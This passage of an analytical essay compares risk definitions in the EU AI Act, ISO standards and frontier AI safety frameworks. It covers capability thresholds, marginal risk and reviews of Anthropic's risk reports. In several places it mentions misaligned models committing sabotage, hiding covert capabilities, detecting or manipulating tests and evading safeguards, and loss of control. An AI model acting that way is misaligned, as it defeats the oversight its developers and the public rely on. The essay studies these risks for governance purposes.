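The brief was not an official position, but the Commission soon adopted much the same view in a formal decision. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request*, dated 23 June 2025, replaced a 2023 request that predated the final Act. It asks CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. For risk management, it requires drafters to use the harm-based definition of risk in Article 3 of the Act.

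More generally, no harmonised standard may contradict a definition in the Act. The ISO 31000 definition would contradict the Act's because it counts gains as risk. If a standard's definition differs from the Act's without contradicting it, the drafters must note the difference in the foreword and in an annex, and state that the Act's definition prevails.

The request also allows drafters to define terms that the Act leaves undefined, such as "harm", as long as the definitions do not contradict the legislators' intent. A definition limited to injury and damage to property would probably contradict that intent, because the Act also protects fundamental rights. The request requires CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on those rights and on data protection.

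European drafters often base their standards on international ones, and the Commission normally encourages this. For the AI Act, however, the Commission advises against it in the preamble to its request unless drafters can ensure that the international standard is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and objectives. A harmonised standard may still require the use of another standard with a different focus if the drafters explain the differences. They could, for example, reuse clauses from 42001 on staff competence or record-keeping while rejecting its definition of risk.

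The request governs the work of CEN and CENELEC, and companies can still use the ISO standards for their own purposes. The new standards must help to ensure that high-risk systems do not pose "unacceptable risks" to public interests, but the Commission did not specify how much risk is acceptable. It gave the drafters about ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, and they missed the deadline. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, covers health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

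### What if people's rights are not an objective?

Defenders of the management definition can reasonably reply to the Commission that an organisation can have any objectives it likes, including protecting other people. The older ISO vocabulary, reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, mentions health and safety and environmental goals alongside financial ones. The Australian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), lists privacy, safety, security and transparency in an annex of potential objectives. If a firm adopts such an objective, harm to applicants is also a risk to the firm's objectives, and the two definitions give largely the same result for that harm.

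But the annex is informative, so a firm can ignore it. Suppose two firms buy the same hiring tool and both follow ISO/IEC 42001. In their impact assessments, both find that the tool will wrongly reject 20 of 500 qualified applicants a year, or 4%, mostly because its training data included few people who had changed careers. Assume no law forbids this. Firm A's objective is to wrongly reject no more than 1%, or five people. Firm B's objectives are to cut its recruitment costs by a fifth and stay within the law.

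Firm A has missed its objective by a wide margin and has to act. The rejections don't affect any of Firm B's objectives unless it starts to run short of good staff, so it can classify the risk as acceptable and carry on. The standard requires organisations to address risks to "prevent or reduce undesired effects", but Firm B may not regard these effects as undesired. An auditor could find that both management systems meet the standard, because each firm has set objectives and criteria and followed them.

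Even Firm A's applicants depend on the firm keeping its promise. If managers raise the limit to 5% next year, the same 20 rejections would meet the target. Under the ISO notes, those rejections may count as a positive effect, because the firm expected up to 25.

The law can partly fix this. If the tool rejected people because of a disability, Firm B's commitment to legal compliance would lead it to include those applicants in its assessment, but it might count them as the expected cost of a lawsuit. If only one applicant in a hundred is likely to sue, that cost could be tiny compared with what the applicants lose. A firm that took its commitment seriously would stop using the tool this way, but the objectives-based definition would not by itself require it to.

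A conscientious organisation can therefore use the ISO standards to protect people. The Joint Research Centre's concern remains, because a regulator also has to deal with organisations that choose other objectives. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the company that sells the tool to assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever its own aims.

The two definitions still differ less in practice than their wording suggests. Under Article 9, the provider is also the first to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, and it might reach the same conclusion as Firm B. But it would have to include the effect on applicants' rights in its risk assessment, where a regulator could see it and disagree with the provider's conclusion.

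### An attempt to merge the vocabularies

Companies that work under both the AI Act and the ISO standards have to keep records that make sense under both. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared vocabulary for this, the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO). An ontology here is a list of concepts and the links between them, written so that software can search it. AIRO has 56 types of concept, taken from sources that include the Act and ISO's risk vocabulary.

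AIRO defines risk as a "state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that could cause harm. Users describe each risk by its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity. The definition takes uncertainty from ISO and the restriction to harm from the Act, so gains don't count as risk, unlike in ISO's definition.

Golpayegani and her three co-authors at Trinity College Dublin also separate consequences from impacts, in response to criticism by Soler Garrido and colleagues. A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk that affects objectives, and an impact is the effect of that consequence on individuals, groups, society or the environment. One of their test cases is Uber's use of facial recognition to check drivers' identities. If the system failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost their contract and their licences, and many of the reported failures involved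 drivers from ethnic minorities. In AIRO's terms, the failed check could be the consequence and the driver's loss of livelihood the impact, so a company that recorded only the failed check would leave out the harm to the driver.

The separation makes the driver harder to overlook, but harm that affects no one's objectives is still a problem. AIRO defines an impact as the outcome of a consequence, and a consequence as something that affects objectives. Read literally, these definitions don't let an assessor count the harm to Firm B's rejected applicants as an impact, because there is no consequence for it to result from. Assessors can avoid this by making it an objective to protect applicants, but that raises the original question of who chooses the objectives.

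The word "uncertainty" causes another difficulty. Uber's system scanned the face of every driver it checked, whether or not it recognised them, so the interference with privacy was certain and is hard to describe as a state of uncertainty. The Act's definition handles this case better because it uses probability, which can be 1.

AIRO also has fields for likelihood and severity, but it has no rule for combining them and does not set an acceptable level of risk. These omissions are reasonable for a vocabulary, but they mean two companies could enter the same values and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

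Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested AIRO on only a few illustrative cases. They offer its wider use as additional evidence. Of 63 works they analysed that cite the original AIRO paper, 22 reused the ontology, and IBM's researchers have built on it. This reuse shows that people find the format convenient, but it is weak evidence that the definition of risk is right, since a developer can reuse the data structure without adopting the definition.

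The vocabulary may also need revision because the Commission has since restricted the harmonisation of ISO standards. Its developers used these standards to fill gaps in the Act because they considered them strong candidates for harmonisation. They also limited AIRO to AI systems, because the Act has a different risk management process for general-purpose models.

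## AI developers set thresholds by what a model can do, 2023 to 2026

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company write its own criteria for acceptable risk. The developers of the most capable AI models have written their own since 2023, for much more serious harms than a wrongly rejected job application. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eight of them set conditions for halting development.

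In such a framework, developers mostly choose an ability that would make a catastrophe easier to cause, test the model for it, and add safeguards if the model has it or may soon have it. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called the capability threshold. A framework could instead limit risk directly, for example by forbidding the release of any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a pandemic.

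### Why developers do not start from probability

Estimates of probability usually rely on a record of accidents, and nobody has yet caused a pandemic with the help of an AI model. Kaplan and Garrick's method shows that a few years without such a pandemic is weak evidence about rare events. Without a record, engineers can sometimes work from a design, for example by calculating how often each valve in a reactor will fail. But Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no such design, because training produces a model's internal structure and no engineer designs it part by part.

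Misuse is also harder to predict than mechanical failure because someone who wants help with a weapon will try many ways of phrasing the request. If one works, that person can publish it, and safeguards that stopped 99% of attempts last week may stop far fewer today. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not guarantee that the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons will hold, because attackers keep adapting. It also warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

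AI models change every few months, so a thorough risk study could be out of date before it is finished. Even capability tests can become outdated. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed so often. It began requiring a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold.

Developers can run a capability test before release, when they can act on the result, but the test leaves out most of what determines the likelihood of harm. If only ten vetted laboratories can use one model and anyone can download another with the same abilities, the two models get the same test score but pose very different risks.

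### What the three frameworks count as severe

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It doesn't define the term by a number of deaths or an amount of money, and Anthropic deliberately did not adopt the definition in California's law.

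The policy has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses another if it can replace the few specialists able to design new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19. A third covers misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies once people rely on such a model so much, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

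A model crosses the remaining threshold, for automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. At double speed, one year would bring two normal years of progress, so if effective computing power normally grows by a factor of 9 each year, it would grow by a factor of 81.

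Anthropic revised this capability threshold in July, and whether a model crosses it now depends partly on the supply of chips. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would stay the same and the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic thinks the trend might simply continue in that case, which is a coherent reason for the rule.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of route. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended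 targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards before release for High capability, and during development as well for Critical capability.

OpenAI had to apply the upper threshold in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with almost any probability, so the announcement gave little information about how likely an attack was. Being unable to rule out the capability is still a sensible reason for caution, because the alternative is to wait for proof, which might come from a real attack.

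Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary, the new version adds lower "Tracked" levels, which trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

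### Who accepts the remaining risk

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule them. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* describes a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind, where an internal body must approve a safety case before a broad release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

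| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in scope | The "most severe potential harms", with no figure | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm |
| What the thresholds cover | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Areas including weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
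| Who accepts the remaining risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, subject to a board committee | An internal governance body |

Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on the values of society, but under AI developers' policies a few executives judge what is tolerable for people who have no say in it. Anthropic will appoint an outside reviewer if it concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and if the public version of its report omits important information. The reviewer can publish criticism but cannot block the model.

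The frameworks are also vague about how much risk may remain. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not state any level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because a developer can state exactly which ability triggers safeguards without saying whether those safeguards must stop nine attacks in ten or 999 in a thousand.

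### How entry tests choose the harms

Before a developer can set a threshold, it has to choose which harms to track. OpenAI has five criteria, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability must meet all of them:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build tests that track the capability.
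- **Severe:** the harm would reach the scale in the definition.
- **Net new:** people could not cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

The 2023 version of the framework also tracked persuasion. A model reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported the change. OpenAI planned to address persuasion through usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and by monitoring for misuse after release.

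Persuasion probably fails the measurability criterion and the last one. Laboratory tests reveal little about how a whole electorate would respond. A propaganda campaign that moves a few voters each week does its damage gradually, and a country can partly repair that damage at the next election. The criteria therefore exclude many slow harms, even if their total damage is very large.

The blogger Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society could not cope with a model at the old Critical level, even with advance warning, and that developers should track dangers long before they become problems. OpenAI can reasonably reply that a threshold nobody can measure gives a false sense of control. But whether a danger can be measured depends partly on what tests exist, so if a harm is serious and there is no test for it, it is better to develop one.

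Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The definition requires that such misuse could reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale, but the harm does not have to be sudden or permanent. The two companies have similar technology, and the difference in their entry tests is enough to explain why they reached opposite decisions about the same danger.

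"Expected harm" also reintroduces probability. But the definition gives no figure for likelihood or severity, so in practice Google DeepMind still has to judge what the model can do.

Anthropic requires each of its risk reports to state the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, but unlike OpenAI, it has no general test for deciding which risks to track. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks. None of the frameworks would cover the applicants rejected by the hiring tool. Anthropic handles dangers below the catastrophic level through its usage policy and other research.

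### Marginal risk and rivals' releases

A model's marginal risk, the risk it adds, depends on what it is compared with. For its High biological capability threshold, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic compares the model with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a model doesn't seem harmless merely because a rival has already released an equally dangerous one.

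Both companies also have clauses with a moving baseline. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the clause to competitive pressure to release models quickly.

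Anthropic went further in February 2026, with a new policy that separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy does not promise that Anthropic will follow those recommendations on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

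Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of AI development, and the careful company loses influence and the chance to do safety research.

A hypothetical example shows the strength of this argument and what it leaves out. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% without any advanced model and 3% with one on the market. Each further model adds only 0.1 percentage points, because most people who want to misuse AI already have what they need. If five developers each release one model, the total is 3.4%.

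| Decision | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All five developers release | 3.4% |
| One of them withdraws | 3.3% |
| All five withdraw | 1.0% |

Each of the five companies can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.1 points. These figures add up to 0.5 points, but together the models raise the risk by 2.4 points. Marginal analysis is therefore useful for estimating what one company can achieve alone, but it reflects the risk imposed by the whole industry poorly, so a regulator who could act on all five would have no reason to use it.

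The example also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, although developers watch each other. If one company relaxes its safeguards because another has weak ones, a third may cite both. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits how far this can go, but its safeguards could still end up only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer.

Anthropic has tried to limit the problem. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The company will also delay development if it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals. If strong evidence shows that every rival with comparable models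 has strong safety measures, Anthropic has promised to match their overall protection, delaying if necessary.

Neither promise to delay applies if just one close rival is careless, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. In that case it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin made a similar complaint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Admitting a promise's limits in advance has some merit, since a promise that fails under competitive pressure is worth little, but the earlier unconditional wording gave outsiders a clear standard for judging the company.

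### How benefits enter the decision

Anthropic's risk reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, a comparison that Kaplan and Garrick thought essential. The company's policy refers to benefits to the world, so its profit should not count by itself.

When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the benefits it discusses include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. A company that believes its presence at the frontier benefits the public will find it easier to justify staying there. The belief may be correct, but the people who hold it also make the final decision and gain financially from it.

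Advanced AI may also benefit many of the people it puts at risk, for example through new medicines, so its benefits and risks fall on the same people more often than the hiring tool's do. But people can't opt out of a pandemic the way a heart patient can refuse a pump, and no framework gives the public a vote on whether the medicines are worth the risk.

### Deriving capability thresholds from risk

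In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that developers first define risk thresholds, then use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood of a given amount of harm, or how much a model may increase that likelihood. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

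Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most one crippling cyberattack on a hospital per decade, or 0.1 a year. An analyst estimates that 1,000 criminals a year will try to use the model for such attacks and that its safeguards will stop 95% of them. To stay within the limit, the model may raise the chance of success for each of the remaining 50 by at most 0.1/50, or 0.2 percentage points. The capability threshold is the level of hacking skill at which the model would raise their chances by that much.

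If the safeguards stop only 80%, 200 criminals get through, and the limit for each falls to 1 in 2,000. The developer then has to set the threshold at a lower level of skill or improve the safeguards. Unlike choosing a threshold by intuition, this calculation shows how the threshold depends on the safeguards.

The estimate also depends heavily on guesses. Nobody knows how many criminals will attempt an attack, and a test score does not convert neatly into a chance of success against a real hospital. Koessler and colleagues' compromise is therefore sensible. The estimate can be rough because it informs the threshold without deciding each release, and critics can see which assumption to dispute.

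Touzet and colleagues want risk estimates to play a larger role. In a December 2025 paper, they define risk modelling as mapping the steps from a source of danger to a harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. They argue that both tasks are needed, because decision-makers have no basis for trade-offs without the estimates, and an analyst who skips the mapping can miss entire paths to disaster. They add that a safety case cannot replace this work, because it is an argument that a system is safe and is not meant to cover every scenario.

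They propose that regulators require developers to build such models, that independent experts audit them, and that regulators compare the results with limits policymakers have set in advance. The proposal's main attraction seems to be that the company that profits from a release would no longer decide how much risk is acceptable. Its weak point is the data, because an auditor who confirms that a developer used 1,000 criminals consistently throughout a model can still hardly check whether that number is right.

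Touzet and colleagues also looked at the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine industries, which all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Developers cannot yet give such guarantees for AI because they do not understand their models well enough, so the paper calls for research into AI systems that engineers can prove are safe.

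### What a "low" rating rests on

Anthropic already publishes conclusions about risk as well as capability, but it states them in words rather than numbers. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after it discovered an eleven-month gap in one of the screening systems that the earlier rating had depended on.

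Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the misalignment rating with eight main claims. For example, it states that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment. These words allow a wide range of meanings. The table multiplies invented figures for a simplified version of the argument.

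| | Optimistic reading | Cautious reading |
|---|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities ("unlikely") | 10% | 30% |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment ("very unlikely") | 2% | 10% |
| Safeguards fail (success "somewhat likely") | 40% | 45% |
| All three together | 0.08% | 1.35% |

The numbers in both columns are consistent with the wording, but the cautious result is about 17 times the optimistic one. Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the three claims are independent. A model with strong covert abilities would be better at hiding misalignment from tests and at evading safeguards, so if the first claim is wrong, the other two become less reliable.

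Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined this part of the report in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

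The basis for a "low" rating affects how long it will last. Good safeguards might still work for the next model, but developers are trying to make their models more capable. A "low" rating that rests mainly on limited ability is a capability threshold in another form, and Anthropic would have to justify it again with each significant improvement.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during publication. Since they saw only the company's own account, their agreement is modest support for the rating. Their criticisms carry more weight because they found the weaknesses in evidence that Anthropic had selected.

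Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, thinks the problem goes beyond one company. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure the danger. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

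METR's work on automated research shows how difficult that is. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support a risk rating of "very low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, cited the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework.

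METR had much more access for this work, including extensive non-public data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate if faster progress is itself dangerous, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion.

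## Systemic and catastrophic risk become legal terms, 2024 to 2026

Some AI risks are now defined in law, and developers cannot change those definitions as they can change their own safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Two American state laws, California's SB 53 (September 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (December 2025), address "catastrophic risk" instead. Both terms cover biological weapons and models that escape human control. They differ on most smaller harms, because the EU definition includes fundamental rights and sets no minimum number of victims, while California's definition covers only deaths, serious injuries and property losses above a fixed size.

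### Article 3(65) clause by clause

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, reprints the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which begins with a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) of the Act defines those capabilities as ones that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve.

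The word "specific" can be read narrowly, to mean that only the most capable models pose the risk, or broadly, to mean that the risk grows with capability. If a model can teach a person with little training to make a nerve agent and weaker models cannot, the risk is specific to high capability on either reading. Now suppose that recruitment companies build hiring tools on the same model, and it marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. A much weaker model might do the same, so this discrimination is not systemic on the narrow reading. It can be systemic on the broad reading if the risk grows with capability, for instance because employers leave more decisions to a better model.

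The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This test applies even to risks such as nerve agents, because the EU passed the Act largely under its power to regulate the internal market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition gives fundamental rights the same standing as public health. The negative effects must be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", but the definition sets no minimum probability.

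Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the companies and users between the model's developer and the people it affects. Discrimination fits this condition well, because one flawed model could be inside three hundred hiring tools. The nerve agent fits it badly, because a single user could do all the damage. On a strict reading, weapons fit the first condition and discrimination fits the last, but neither risk clearly meets both. Recital 110 of the Act supports a looser reading of both conditions, since it lists weapons and harmful bias as examples of systemic risk. The recital isn't binding, but it is good evidence of what the legislators intended.

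### When a model counts as posing systemic risk

The extra duties apply before anybody has found a systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*). The law presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers (copy of the article published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm).

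A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies.

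A provider can challenge the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal blog post, explains that the provider has to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of computation among the criteria, and the annex also includes the number of users.

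The European Commission says a model may pose systemic risks because it is very capable, or because it significantly affects the market "for other reasons". But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk to include only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A mediocre model with a hundred million users could therefore be designated for its impact and face the extra duties without posing any risk that meets the definition.

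### From six compulsory risks to four

The Act requires providers to deal with systemic risks but has no binding list of them, so the drafters of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models had to write one. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

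The first draft, in November 2024, listed six risks for providers to treat as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four were compulsory. Automated AI research was no longer a separate category, and discrimination had moved to a list of other risks that providers could consider, which also included threats to privacy and freedom of expression. Providers would select the risks they thought "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation".

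Civil-society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe objected that this made fundamental rights optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, that a voluntary code should not narrow a law legislators had agreed on. Their objection has a firm basis in the Act, which names fundamental rights without ranking them below anything else.

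The preamble to the third draft gives a partial answer, warning that the absence of a specific measure "does not absolve" providers from dealing with systemic risks. The word "specific" in Article 3(65) is a better defence of the change. Weak models also produce discriminatory results, and EU law already regulates the hiring tools that companies build on them. This argument is reasonable when one hiring tool is at fault but weaker when the fault is in the shared model, because each of the three hundred companies can test its own tool but usually cannot retrain the model.

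The final Code of July 2025 kept four systemic risks on its list, but providers now have to search for others as well. The examples they must draw on include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, democratic processes and concentration of power. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code's demands went further than the Act, while the parliamentarians objected to what the Code left out.

### The four specified risks and the search for others

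Every signatory has to assess four risks, whatever its model is for. The first is that the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier to build. The second is cyber offence, which means enabling sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure. The third is loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

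This list differs from the developers' own. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so for the EU they have to assess risks that their own frameworks do not track in this way: manipulation in OpenAI's case and cyberattacks in Anthropic's.

A provider looks for other risks by compiling a list from five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then considers the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. The Code lists three "essential characteristics", taken from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the market, and can spread through the value chain. Six other characteristics contribute but are not essential, such as how fast the harm could happen and how hard it would be to reverse.

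The provider of the model that marks down parents has to put discrimination on its list. Three hundred hiring tools and a million applicants would be strong evidence of market impact and spread. But the provider could point out that its much weaker 2022 model had the same bias and conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It could then stop assessing the discrimination and still have followed every step.

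The AI Office would have grounds to question a provider's conclusion that no rights risk is worth assessing. The Code lists discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk, along with misalignment and a tendency to deceive. It also requires providers to report to the AI Office on how they identify systemic risks, so the Office can see their reasoning. When enforcement began, the Commission named fundamental rights as a systemic risk alongside weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

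The rules on reporting incidents cover rights more firmly. A signatory has 15 days to report a serious incident in which its model led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or to serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment. It has ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A single death is enough to require a report, and the provider must report an incident even if it had not identified the risk beforehand.

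### Risk tiers and the decision to go ahead

For each systemic risk, the provider writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a phrase, such as the Code's example of "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". The provider then compares the model with risk tiers it has defined itself.

The Code requires tiers to be measurable and defined by model capabilities, although providers may add risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. For cyber offence, a hypothetical set might have a first tier for models that can exploit known flaws, a second for models that can find new flaws in ordinary business software, and a third for models that can attack a well-defended power grid unaided. A provider whose model has reached the second tier would describe the safeguards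 needed at that tier and estimate when it will reach the third.

Each decision must include a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose the third tier starts at a score of 60% on a set of hacking tasks. Past tests have underestimated models by up to 8 points, and users have gained another 7 after release by giving models better tools. A careful provider would then treat the tier as starting at 45%. The Code does not say how large the margin should be, so a less careful provider could choose 5 points and argue that this was "appropriate".

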